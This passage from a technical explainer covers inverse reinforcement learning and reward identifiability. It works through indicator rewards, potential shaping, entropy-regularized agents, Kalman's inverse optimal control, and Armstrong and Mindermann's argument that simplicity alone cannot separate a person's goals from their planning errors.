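Another reply is to change the agent by forcing it to explore, since a dogmatic AIXI never tries anything else and so never finds out that hell is imaginary. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp explores in this way. In every computable environment, and whichever universal machine is used, the average gap between its value and the best value available from its current position shrinks to zero. Leike and Hutter regard this property, *weak asymptotic optimality*, as the only proposed standard for such agents that is both achievable and non-trivial. An agent with a dogmatic prior can fail to meet it.

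But they doubt that it is a good standard. To meet it, BayesExp must take exploratory actions that it predicts will very probably be extremely damaging or dangerous. An agent can also meet the standard by walking into a trap where nothing it does makes any difference, because its value then equals the best value available there, which may be close to zero.

The prior matters much less if the list of worlds contains no traps. Leike and Hutter mention one such case, Markov decision processes in which the agent can always get from any state to any other. If the agent also looks further and further ahead as time passes, the Bayes-optimal policy eventually does as well as possible, because no mistake is permanent. But this guarantee covers only the long run. An agent could act in any way for its first million steps and still satisfy it, so we can never tell from a finite record of behaviour that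 an agent falls short.

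## Building a reward function for any policy

An interpreter who may choose the reward function can always find one that makes the agent's behaviour optimal, even if the world is just two rooms joined by a door and the agent knows exactly how it works. This doesn't require the imaginary hell or the long list of possible worlds that the dogmatic prior does.

### Paying for the policy itself

The taste recipe, which made the left-turning machine optimal, works in any Markov decision process for any deterministic policy $\pi$, one that always takes the same action in the same state. The *indicator reward* pays the agent 1 for the action that $\pi$ takes and 0 for any other:

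$$R(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Since $\pi$ receives the maximum reward at every step, a policy that departs from it in some state receives one unit less there and cannot make up the loss later. Therefore, only $\pi$ is optimal from every starting state. Skalse and colleagues use the same reward function in their one-line proof, but with every reward lower by 1. The argument does not depend on the transition probabilities, so the same reward function works in every environment with those states and actions.

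The construction explains less about a policy that randomizes. If an agent turns left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, both turns have to earn 1, and then always turning right is optimal too. The reward explains why the agent avoids the actions it never takes, but not why it turns left nine times as often as right. The construction is also limited for policies that depend on the past. An agent that alternates between left and right at the same junction can be uniquely optimal only if the reward also depends on what happened before. Skalse and colleagues credit Jan Leike and others with a proof for history-dependent policies that uses such rewards.

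A constant reward also makes every policy optimal, because it leaves the agent indifferent among them. So if the reward function is unrestricted, every policy is optimal for more than one reward function.

The 1 in the indicator reward can be replaced by any positive number, provided it is the same in every state. Cao and colleagues remark that any positive reward for the observed action would do, with 0 for the others, but the observed policy may not be optimal if that reward varies between states. Suppose an agent always stays where it is, and staying gives a reward of 0.01 in one room and 100 in the other. In the first room, the agent ought to leave, so always staying is not optimal.

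### The rewards that fit an observed policy

In 2000 the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the full set of fitting rewards for an agent whose reward depends only on the state. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result. Write the reward as a vector $R$ with one number per state. Let $P_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$, and $P_\pi$ the matrix under the observed policy. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action $a$,

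$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

in every component. The vector $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ gives the value of following $\pi$ from each state. Multiplying it by $P_a$ averages those values over the states to which $a$ might lead. The condition therefore means that in no state would a different action lead, on average, to somewhere better.

In the two-room world, the agent can stay in its room or go to the other one. If it stays in room 1 and leaves room 2, the condition reduces to $R_1 \ge R_2$, so the observer learns that room 1 is at least as good as room 2, but not by how much. If the agent always stays where it is, its behaviour in room 1 requires $R_1 \ge R_2$ and its behaviour in room 2 requires $R_2 \ge R_1$, so the rewards must be equal. The same holds for an agent that always switches rooms. Two of the four deterministic policies are therefore optimal only if the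 agent is indifferent between the rooms. The indicator reward makes either of these policies uniquely optimal, but it rewards actions, which this class of rewards does not allow.

Amin and Singh divide the remaining ambiguity into two kinds. *Representational unidentifiability* covers differences between rewards that no behaviour could reveal. Multiplying every reward by a positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, changes no optimal policy in any environment, so the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) represent the same preferences. Amin and Singh also include the constant reward here, because no experiment can rule it out. An indifferent agent may happen to act exactly like one with a real preference, so an algorithm that always recognized indifferent agents would misjudge some others. Amin and Singh therefore ask an algorithm to recover the reward, up to scaling and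 shifting, only when the true reward is not constant.

*Experimental unidentifiability* arises when two reward functions would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in the one observed. Suppose there are three connected rooms, with rewards of either (1, 0.9, 0) or (1, 0.1, 0). The agent heads for room 1 in both cases. To tell the reward functions apart, an experimenter could make the agent choose between living in room 2 and a 50/50 gamble between rooms 1 and 3. The agent should choose room 2 if its reward is 0.9 and the gamble if it is 0.1. Gambles with other odds would narrow down the reward for room 2 further.

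Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can set the transition probabilities freely needs only a logarithmic number of experiments to learn everything about an agent's reward function that behaviour can reveal. If the experimenter must choose from a fixed list of environments, picking the most informative one each time is close to the best possible plan. One of their examples is a psychologist who redesigns a mouse's maze.

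### Potential shaping

Rewards that pay for actions or transitions leave a further ambiguity, known as *potential shaping*. Choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, called its potential, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$ to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

On entering a state, the agent receives $\gamma$ times its potential. One step later it pays back the full potential, which discounting has by then reduced to the same amount. The payments cancel all along the path, except for the potential of the starting state:

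$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Shaping subtracts the same amount from the return of every policy that starts from $s_0$, so their ranking does not change. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment, but it can change which action gives the higher immediate reward at a particular step.

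### Agents that randomize

To explain why an agent takes one action more often than another, researchers often assume that it values variety in its own choices. At each step, such an *entropy-regularized* agent receives its reward $f(s,a)$ plus $\lambda$ times the entropy of its choice, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over its actions. Its best policy is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - v(s)}{\lambda}\right), \qquad Q(s,a) = f(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

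where $v(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$ and $T$ gives the transition probabilities. When $\lambda$ is close to zero the agent nearly always takes the best action, and when $\lambda$ is large it chooses almost at random.

Economists derive the same policy from different assumptions. In their *dynamic discrete choice* models, the agent always takes the best action, but its payoffs include random shocks that only the agent sees. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that, with suitable scaling, the two models predict the same behaviour. An observer therefore can't tell from any record of states and actions whether the agent likes variety or has reasons the observer can't see.

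Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows the transition probabilities, $\gamma$, $\lambda$ and the exact policy, which gives every action some probability. They prove that the observer can still choose any value function $v$ at all, and that each choice fixes exactly one reward:

$$f(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a \mid s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s') + v(s)$$

The formula comes from taking logarithms in the policy equation and solving for $f$. An agent with this reward has the chosen value function $v$. Its $Q(s,a)$ equals $\lambda\log\pi(a \mid s) + v(s)$, so its value is $v(s)$ plus $\lambda$ times the logarithm of the summed action probabilities. The probabilities sum to one, so the logarithm is zero and the value is $v(s)$.

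As an example, let $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, and suppose the agent stays with probability 0.9 in room 1 and 0.5 in room 2. The table gives the rewards for two choices of $v$.

| Action | Probability | Reward if $v=(0,0)$ | Reward if $v=(10,0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in room 1 | 0.9 | −0.105 | 0.895 |
| Go from room 1 | 0.1 | −2.303 | 7.697 |
| Stay in room 2 | 0.5 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| Go from room 2 | 0.5 | −0.693 | −9.693 |

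In room 1, the policy is the same under the (0,0) and (10,0) rewards, even though staying has the higher immediate reward under the first and going has a much higher one under the second. With $v=(10,0)$, an agent that stays gets 0.895 immediately plus a discounted future value of 0.9 × 10, for a total of 9.895. An agent that goes gets 7.697 and moves to a room with a value of 0. The difference is 2.197, the natural logarithm of 9, as required for nine-to-one odds of staying.

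The policy does not determine the rewards uniquely because there are more rewards than independent probabilities. Two rooms and two actions give four rewards, but the policy has only two independent probabilities, one for each room. In general, one number per state can be chosen freely.

The (0,0) reward is a degenerate solution because it is the logarithm of the policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) show in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that when a standard inverse reinforcement learning method is restricted to rewards of this form, it solves the same problem as fitting the policy directly by maximum likelihood. The reward it returns is the logarithm of the fitted policy. Cao and colleagues add that many common methods implicitly assume a constant value function, and therefore an agent that ignores the future.

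The two rewards in the table differ by a potential shaping, with the value function as the potential. Kang gives the general theorem that two rewards produce the same entropy-regularized policy if and only if they differ by such a shaping, and credits it to the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar and to Cao and colleagues. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the identifiability results to continuous states and actions. They also prove that one method's error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, but they weight the error by how strongly each part of the reward affects the fit, and more data does not help with a part that leaves behaviour unchanged.

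### A jammed door

An observer who only wants to imitate the agent in the same two rooms can use either reward, but the choice matters once the environment changes. The economist Robert Lucas made this point about economic policy in 1976. Economists had fitted their models to people's past behaviour, but that behaviour was a best response to the policies of the time. If the government changes its policy, people respond differently and the fitted pattern no longer holds. Cao and colleagues cite this *Lucas critique* to explain why an observer may need the agent's actual reward rather than one that only fits its behaviour.

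Suppose the door jams, so that neither action changes the room. The future is then the same whatever the agent does, so only the immediate reward affects its choice. In room 1, the agent would stay with probability 0.9 under the (0,0) reward, as before, but would push at the door with probability 0.999 under the (10,0) reward.

Even this prediction depends on whether the agent receives the 7.697 for trying to go or for arriving. If the reward is for trying, the agent should keep pushing. If the reward follows the shaping formula and depends on where the agent ends up, a failed attempt gives only −2.303 + 10 − 9, or −1.303. Staying still gives 0.895, so the agent stays with probability 0.9, and the two reward functions again give the same prediction. While the door worked, every attempt succeeded, so no observation could have distinguished a reward for trying from a reward for arriving, and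 the choice between these descriptions is another free parameter.

### What a second environment adds

If the observer can also watch the agent with the door jammed, and rewards depend only on the room and the action, the ambiguity goes away. Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose we observe the policies of two agents with the same reward, or of one agent twice, under different discount factors or transition probabilities. If the two settings differ enough, either no reward fits both policies or exactly one does, up to an added constant. The precise condition is that a certain system of linear equations has only the obvious solutions. The jammed door meets this condition in the two-room world. A discount factor of zero would too, since like the jammed door it makes the agent choose by immediate reward alone.

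A simulated world with ten states, five actions and a randomly generated reward illustrates the theorem. Using the optimal policy for a discount factor of 0.95, a search from six random starting points found rewards that reproduced the policy almost perfectly, but none was the true one. Adding the optimal policy for a discount factor of 0.25 let the search recover the true reward each time, up to a constant and a small numerical error.

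The possibility that no reward fits both policies matters as much as uniqueness, because it means the agent's behaviour can refute the model. With the door working, the agent's odds of staying are 9 to 1 in room 1 and 1 to 1 in room 2, so their product is 9. Under any reward, the product must still be 9 when the door jams, because the difference in value between the rooms raises the odds of staying in one room and lowers them by the same factor in the other. If the agent stays half the time in both rooms after the door jams, the product is 1, and no reward function accounts for its behaviour in both settings.

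The test works only if the interpreter assumes that the agent has the same reward in both settings. An interpreter who lets the reward change with the environment can again explain any behaviour. The interpreter must also assume that the agent is optimal in the entropy-regularized sense in both settings, with known values of $\lambda$ and $\gamma$, and that it knows the door is jammed (an agent's beliefs in a new setting are a problem in themselves). An experimenter can easily vary the discount factor in a simulation, but can hardly change how much a person cares about the future. Redesigning a maze is more practical, but the new maze must be different enough. If the environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated probabilities become large errors in the reward.

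### Other ways to fix the reward

The observer can instead require the reward to depend only on the state. An entropy-regularized agent in the two-room world then gets the same immediate reward whether it stays or goes, so its choices depend only on the difference in value between the rooms. By the same cancellation as before, the product of its odds must be 1. The agent in the table has a product of 9, so no state-only reward fits its policy, although infinitely many rewards fit it if they may depend on actions. An agent that stays with probability 0.9 in room 1 and 0.1 in room 2 does meet the condition. Its reward is then unique up to a constant, and is 2.44 higher per step in room 1 than in room 2.

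Economists usually fix the reward by specifying the payoff of one "anchor" action in every state. Kang's example is John Rust's study of when a bus company replaces its engines, where the analyst takes the cost of a new engine as given instead of estimating it from the data. Kang proves that an anchor makes the reward unique and stresses that it is a normalization, which does not limit the preferences the model can represent.

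The choice of anchor does affect what the analyst concludes, though. If the analyst sets the reward for going to 0 in both rooms, the agent in the table gets 1.43 for staying in room 1 and 0.76 for staying in room 2. If the analyst instead sets the reward for staying to 0, the agent gets −7.49 for going from room 1 and 5.29 for going from room 2. In room 2, staying has the higher reward under the first convention, and going does under the second. The result shows which action is better rewarded only if the analyst has independent grounds for the anchor, such as a price list for engines.

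Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning is a machine-learning method designed to separate, using the data, the part of the agent's apparent preference that is reward from the part that is potential. Kang finds that it removes the shaping ambiguity only if the reward depends on states alone, the transitions are deterministic, the observed states are suitably connected, and training reaches its exact optimum.

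### Wrong assumptions about the agent

To infer a reward from a policy, an observer needs a *behavioural model*, a rule that specifies which policy an agent with a given reward would follow. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies three standard models: agents that always act optimally, entropy-regularized agents, and "Boltzmann-rational" agents, which choose better actions with exponentially higher probability. None of them describes people accurately. The models usually assume that an agent discounts each further step by the same factor and is indifferent to risk, whereas studies suggest that people discount the near future more steeply than the distant future and that many avoid or seek risk.

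Skalse and Abate do not expect anyone to find a fully correct model of human behaviour, so they ask how wrong a model can be before the inferred reward is also wrong. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for each of the three behavioural models. They also cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, in which a wrong behavioural model could lead to large errors in the inferred reward and a more accurate model reduced them.

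In the two-room world, assuming the wrong discount factor can lead to a harmless mistake or a serious one. One agent stays with probability 0.9 in room 1 and 0.1 in room 2, and its reward depends only on the room. If its discount factor is 0.9 but the observer assumes 0.45, the observer correctly infers that room 1 has the higher reward but puts the difference at 4.88 per step, twice the true figure. Another agent has the (10,0) reward, and the observer assumes that it ignores the future. Because this agent stays in room 1 nine times out of ten, the observer infers that staying there has a higher reward than going, when the true rewards are 0.895 for staying and 7.697 for going.

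Both observers fit the policy perfectly, so the mistake can't be detected from the fit. The observer could try to infer the behavioural model, including the ways the agent plans badly, from the same data, but that adds another free parameter.

### Behaviour that no reward in the class explains

Control engineers met the inverse problem before computer scientists did. Cao and colleagues trace it back to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 when a linear controller is optimal for some quadratic cost. The simplest case has a single quantity $x$, the error from a target, which grows if left alone. A controller pushes back with a force proportional to the error:

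$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x + u, \qquad u = -kx$$

Suppose the cost is the integral over time of $qx^2 + u^2$, where $q$ is the price of error relative to effort and cannot be negative. Let $px^2$ be the lowest possible cost from an error of $x$ onwards. Under the best control, the cost paid at each moment exactly matches the fall in the cost still to come, so

$$\min_u\big[\,qx^2 + u^2 + 2px(x+u)\,\big] = 0$$

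The minimum is at $u = -px$, so the gain $k$ equals $p$. Substituting it back gives $q = k^2 - 2k$.

Any gain above 1 brings the error down to zero. A gain of 3 is optimal only for $q = 3$. A gain of 1.5 would require $q = -0.75$, which would reward errors. No cost function in the class makes gains between 1 and 2 optimal, because $q$ cannot be negative. If $q$ could be negative, and the controller were compared only with others that also bring the error down to zero, every gain above 1 would be optimal for some $q$.

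Kalman's general condition covers systems with many variables and one control input, written $dx/dt = Fx + gu$ with $u = -k^{\top}x$. If the input can influence every part of the system and the controller makes it stable, the controller is optimal for some cost of this kind exactly when

$$\big|\,1 + k^{\top}(i\omega I - F)^{-1}g\,\big| \ge 1$$

at every frequency $\omega$. In engineering terms, the feedback must not amplify a disturbance at any frequency. An engineer can check this on a real controller without knowing what its designer wanted.

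Cao and colleagues find an even stricter test for an entropy-regularized controller that works in discrete steps. If the reward is quadratic and cannot depend on the action, the controller's average response to the current state must have one exact slope. When the size of the random disturbances is fixed, this slope completely cancels the current state's effect on the next state, because a controller whose reward does not penalize effort has no reason to correct an error gradually.

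Even when rewards can depend on both states and actions, some claims about more than one policy fit no reward function. For example, no reward function makes "always stay" and "always go" the only optimal deterministic policies in the two-room world. If both are optimal, staying and going must be equally good in each room, so the two policies that stay in one room and go in the other are optimal as well. It is also impossible for exactly three of the four policies to be optimal. Skalse and colleagues studied the same world with a discount factor of 0.5 and found that any reward that gives three of the policies equal value gives the fourth that value too.

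Finding a reward that produces a given ranking of policies is harder still. Four policies can be ranked from best to worst in 24 ways without ties, and Skalse and colleagues found that rewards can produce only 12 of them. For instance, no reward puts "always stay" first and "always go" second. Any policy that is not optimal can be improved by changing its action in a single room, so the second-best policy must differ from the best in only one room. An observer who sees an agent always stay learns nothing from the fact that some reward fits. But if the observer forbids that policy and the agent then picks "always go" from the remaining three, the only rewards for states and actions that explain both choices are those that make all four policies equally good.

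## Inferring goals when the agent may plan badly

A woman plays chess every evening and nearly always loses. She may be trying to win and doing it badly, trying to lose, perhaps to please her opponent, and doing it well, or moving her pieces out of habit and wanting nothing from the game. An observer can infer her goal only by assuming something about how she chooses moves to reach a goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens if the observer has to infer both the goal and how the agent acts on it.

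### Planners

A *planner* models behaviour as a map $p$ from reward functions to policies. It includes all of the agent's skill, biases and errors. A pair $(p,R)$ is *compatible* with the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. The observer sees only $\pi$ and wants to know $R$.

Every reward function is compatible with every policy. To prove it, choose any reward function $R$ and any policy $\pi$, and let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ for every reward. A chess player's moves are therefore compatible with a wish to win, to lose, or to arrange her pawns in a pretty pattern.

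In the two-room world, a second environment let the observer determine the reward because the observer already knew how the agent planned. Adding another environment doesn't help here because Armstrong and Mindermann give the observer the whole policy $\pi$, so there is no more behaviour to observe. If we offer the woman a prize for losing, her moves in those games are also part of $\pi$, and a planner that returns $\pi$ for any reward returns them too.

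### Half the worst possible regret

Suppose a chess program takes over the woman's games and tries to give her what she wants. Its *regret* is its shortfall $\Delta$, measured by her true reward. Reversing the sign of every reward reverses the sign of every policy's value, so the best policy for $-R$ is the worst for $R$. For any policy $\pi'$ that the program follows,

$$\Delta(\pi',R)+\Delta(\pi',-R)=\max_{\pi''}J_R(\pi'')-\min_{\pi''}J_R(\pi'')$$

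The right-hand side is the largest regret that any policy could have under $R$. If $R is chosen to make this as large as possible, then whatever the program does, its regret under at least one of $R$ and $-R$ is no less than half of that maximum. The woman's behaviour is compatible with both. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from work by Tom Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals.

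If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, a program that always wins has a regret of 0 if she wants to win and 2 if she wants to lose. A program that always draws has a regret of 1 either way, which is the lowest worst-case regret any program can achieve. The expected regret could be much smaller if the observer had good reason to think one goal more probable, but her moves alone don't provide such a reason.

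### Preferring short explanations

When theories fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. A standard measure of an object's simplicity is its *description length*, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. AIXI's prior weights environments by description length, and one might hope that a similar *simplicity prior* would favour a sensible planner and reward over contrived ones.

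Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it does not, and begin with three degenerate pairs that fit any policy.

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the chess player |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns her policy for any reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | The indicator reward: 1 for each move she would make, 0 for others | She wants to make exactly these moves |
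| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each move she would make, 0 for others | She dislikes exactly these moves and always makes them |

All three are nearly as short as any compatible pair can be:

1. Take the shortest compatible pair. A few more bits of program apply its planner to its reward and output the policy, so the policy cannot be much longer than the pair.
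2. A few more bits turn the policy into a degenerate pair, for example by adding the instruction "ignore the reward and do this".
3. The degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest compatible pair. If that takes 10,000 bits and the two conversions take 50, the degenerate pair takes at most 10,050.

They then argue that a *reasonable* pair, one that agrees with human judgements about what counts as a mistake, is probably much longer. It has to specify the regret of each action, meaning how far the action falls short of what the person wants. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to get the size of each such effect right. In the degenerate pairs, the regret is trivial: zero everywhere,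 or one unit at every step for the anti-greedy planner.

Judgements about mistakes also seem to depend on more than the behaviour being judged. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A reasonable pair must include a choice among such judgements, which takes extra bits.

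The last part of the argument concerns a pair with the opposite goal. Define the negative of a planner by $-p(R)=p(-R)$. Then

$$-p(-R)=p(R)=\pi$$

so if $(p,R)$ fits, $(-p,-R)$ fits too, and its description needs only two extra minus signs. Applied to the chess player, this turns "wants to win and plays badly" into "wants to lose and plays well".

### How much of the argument holds

Description length depends on the programming language, as it did for AIXI, and a language could be designed to encode the reasonable pair as the single character 0. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their result to languages in which the conversions are short, and rely on intuition for how short they must be. But degenerate pairs that are only "nearly as short" may not be short enough, because under a simplicity prior 50 extra bits make a pair about $10^{15}$ times less probable. The degenerate pairs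 are more probable than the reasonable pair only if they are shorter.

Armstrong and Mindermann present that last claim as a conjecture, and it is the weakest step in their argument. It depends on whether the shortest program for the behaviour already contains the reasonable pair. They show that human judgements about rationality are complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too, so this doesn't settle the question. For a simple chess program, the shortest program probably does contain the reasonable pair. The shortest way to specify its move in every position is likely to be its own code, which consists of a rule for scoring positions and a search a few moves deep. The degenerate pairs would have to include that code and add a wrapper, so the reasonable pair would be the shortest. A person might be similar, or the shortest description of a person might be a model of neurons with no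 part that corresponds to a reward, but nobody has found either description.

This objection doesn't rule out the opposite pair. Searching for the lowest score takes no more code than searching for the highest, so the chess program can be rewritten, at almost the same length, as an agent that wants to lose but whose backwards search picks the worst moves for losing. A double negation can also disguise any theory in physics, and nobody worries about it there. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* accepts the comparison but points out that physicists can use either of two theories that make identical predictions. A helper, however, must choose between two accounts of a person's preferences to decide whether to help her win or lose.

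Other measures of simplicity do little better. Counting running time as well as length doesn't rule out the indifferent planner, which takes no longer to run than the policy itself. Requiring only the reward to be simple still allows the zero reward, and requiring only the planner to be simple still allows the greedy planner. If the planner and the reward must be about equally complex, an interpreter can meet that requirement by using one degenerate pair in half of the situations and another in the rest.

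### Assuming that people are nearly rational

Most methods avoid the problem by assuming that people usually choose better actions over worse ones. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how much depends on this assumption in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They simulated agents that moved around a 14-by-14 grid with rewards on seven squares. Some agents planned optimally and others were short-sighted, overconfident or otherwise biased. They used a neural network to model how each agent planned. To score an inferred reward, they gave it to an optimal planner and measured how much of the available true reward that planner collected. They also tested how well the fitted planner and reward predicted the agent's moves after the walls changed. The table gives the results for the agent that planned optimally.

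| How they obtained the planner | True reward collected | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed that the agent was optimal | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Assumed that the agent was noisily rational | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learned it from tasks with known rewards | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Started it near optimal, then fitted it together with the reward | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Fitted it together with the reward from scratch | 2.6% | 72.4% |

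The fit from scratch predicted the agent's moves best but recovered almost none of the reward. It also collected 2.6% of the reward for each of the eleven other simulated agents, most of them biased. The fitted reward was useful only with the fitted planner, so accurate predictions, even in new surroundings, were no evidence that this reward was right.

Starting the planner near optimal raised the average over all twelve agents to 86.4%, compared with 67.0% for assuming optimality and 79.7% for assuming noisy rationality. But the neural network planned imprecisely. For the optimal agent, an exact planning algorithm with the right assumption collected 98.1%. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from using a learned planner outweighed the benefit of learning the biases.

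Assuming near-rationality can also mislead an observer about someone who makes systematic mistakes. Suppose the chess player faces ten critical positions, each with one good move and one blunder, and she blunders in six. The observer assumes that a player with a goal makes the move that serves it with probability 0.8, and that a player with no goal picks at random. The ten moves then have a probability of $0.8^4\times0.2^6$ if she wants to win and $0.8^6\times0.2^4$ if she wants to lose, which makes them 16 times as likely if she wants to lose. They are a little over twice as likely again if she has no goal. The observer will conclude that she isn't trying to win, even if she is.

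### Learning the planner where the goal is known

An observer who knows what someone wants in one setting can learn from her choices there how she plans, then use that to infer her goal in settings where it is unknown. Shah and colleagues' version of this method collected 89.5% of the reward on average, the best of the five. Economists had already proposed the same idea for people. Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, imagine a woman betting on a fair coin. After three heads in a row, she prefers a bet that pays \$85 on heads and \$120 on tails to one that pays \$120 on heads and \$90 on tails, although the first is worth \$102.50 on average and the second \$105. After three tails she makes the mirror-image choice, and with no previous tosses she takes the better bet. If she simply prefers more money to less, she must believe that a run of one side makes the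 other side more likely, which is the gambler's fallacy.

Now suppose that after three heads she prefers a bet that gives her four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to one that gives her five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. She gives up a piece of fruit to have the oranges on tails, which she thinks is due, so she likes oranges more. An observer who assumed she was rational about coins could not have concluded this.

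Someone determined to call the gambler rational can say that she enjoys betting on a change. Kőszegi and Rabin concede that a rational model can always reproduce a mistaken person's behaviour in this way. They prefer to explain her bets by the gambler's fallacy because it predicts what she will do in other settings, while the taste for change has to be adjusted to each new choice. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), they discuss the fear that mistakes will become "a free parameter to fit any situation", and answer that standard economics also needs assumptions that choices cannot confirm. For example, if a person always chooses cake over a painful death, her choices can't rule out that she would be happiest if death were imposed on her with no alternative, so economists use common sense to rule it out.

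The method assumes that people make the same mistakes in both settings. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people probably use different rules of thumb for different tasks. A chess player may blunder for different reasons when playing for a prize than when playing at home.

When the observer does know how the agent plans, the agent's errors can help reveal its goals. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated agents with eight kinds of bias in small random environments and calculated exactly what an observer could infer about their rewards. Seven of the eight biases, at some strength, made the agent's behaviour more informative than a perfectly rational agent's. In one of their driving examples, a rational driver merges in the same way whether or not she cares much about speed, but a short-sighted driver who cares about speed starts to overtake.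 But if the observer mistook a biased agent for a noisily rational one, the resulting estimates could be worse than if the observer had ignored its behaviour and kept the prior.

Recent work in robotics makes narrower assumptions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) models each demonstrator as following the true reward $r$ plus a personal error $\epsilon$, with a parameter for how randomly the demonstrator acts. One person's choices depend only on the sum $r+\epsilon$, so separating the two requires several demonstrators and an assumption about how their errors differ. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot points out features that a person's earlier demonstrations left unclear, then asks for new ones. The model allows how carefully the person demonstrates each feature to change between the two sets, but assumes the reward stays the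 same.

### Mistakes that come from limited computation

Another proposal derives people's mistakes from the limits on how much they can work out. Salant and Spenkuch (2022), in *Complexity and Choice*, studied hundreds of millions of chess moves by experienced players. They found that players chose the best move less often when it was complex to evaluate, and chose bad moves more often when those were complex.

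Suppose that, in the ten critical positions, the player's four good moves came in simple positions and her six blunders in complex ones. Assume also that a player makes the move that serves her goal with probability 0.95 in a simple position and 0.5 in a complex one. With only the assumed planner changed, the same moves now favour wanting to win over wanting nothing by 13 to 1, and over wanting to lose by about 130,000 to 1. The assumption would fail if she had blundered in the simple positions and played well in the complex ones, because a wish to win combined with this planner would not explain those moves.

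*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) uses a planner with limited computation to infer what a person intends when showing a robot a task. It allows for limits in both choosing the steps and carrying out the movements. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that this kind of approach can cover human behaviour in general. One could describe many biases as the best use of limited computation in the environments where humans evolved, but they think this would be extremely difficult in practice. It would also assume that human goals are roughly those of evolution.

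A comment on *Reward learning summary*, a LessWrong post, proposes an "evolutionary prior" that favours planners which would earn a high average reward across randomly chosen simple goals. This prior counts against the indifferent planner, which ignores its goal, and heavily against the anti-greedy one. But a perfect planner scores highest, and it fits any policy when paired with the indicator reward, so the chess player's blunders would count as things she wants. To avoid this, the observer also has to penalize complicated rewards and decide how to weigh complexity in the reward against loss of skill in the planner.

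### Utility functions defined by description length

Some definitions of an agent's goals combine simplicity with an assumption of competence. Oesterheld (2016), in *Formalizing preference utilitarianism in physical world models*, asks what utility function to ascribe to an arbitrary physical object $x$, and answers with Bayes' rule:

$$P(u\mid x)\propto P(x\mid u)\,P(u)$$

The prior $P(u)$ is higher for utility functions with short descriptions. The likelihood $P(x\mid u)$ is the probability that an approximately rational agent who wanted to maximize $u$ would have chosen the object $x$. If many other objects would have served equally well, each has a low probability, so achieving something that would have happened anyway is weak evidence that it was the object's goal. Oesterheld's example is increasing entropy, which nearly every object does.

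Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, also use description length, but to score how intelligent an agent's code is. The score is relative to a loss function, a prior and a baseline mixture of policies, and they suggest simplicity priors for the last two. A comparison with a baseline can also test goals. In such a test, a utility function gets one bit for each halving of the share of random policies that do at least as well by it as the agent, minus its description length. For the left-turning machine at ten junctions, only one policy in 1,024 always turns left, so "likes left turns" gets 10 bits and takes perhaps three or four to describe. A utility function copied from an arbitrary sequence of turns also gets 10 bits but takes about 10 to describe, so its net score is about zero. The zero reward and "hates left turns" get no bits, because every policy does at least as well by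 them as the machine does.

Such definitions exclude the degenerate and opposite pairs because they require the planner to do better than chance, so simplicity is needed only to choose among rewards. Like any assumption of near-rationality, they have trouble with the chess player, because they count her as trying to lose if she does worse than someone who moves at random. Oesterheld accepts that the prior is ultimately subjective and that the likelihood depends on what we mean by having a goal.

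### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the observer needs *normative assumptions* about what kinds of reward are plausible or what counts as approximately rational, and that observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. They compare their result to David Hume's claim that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is. People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people already share such assumptions.

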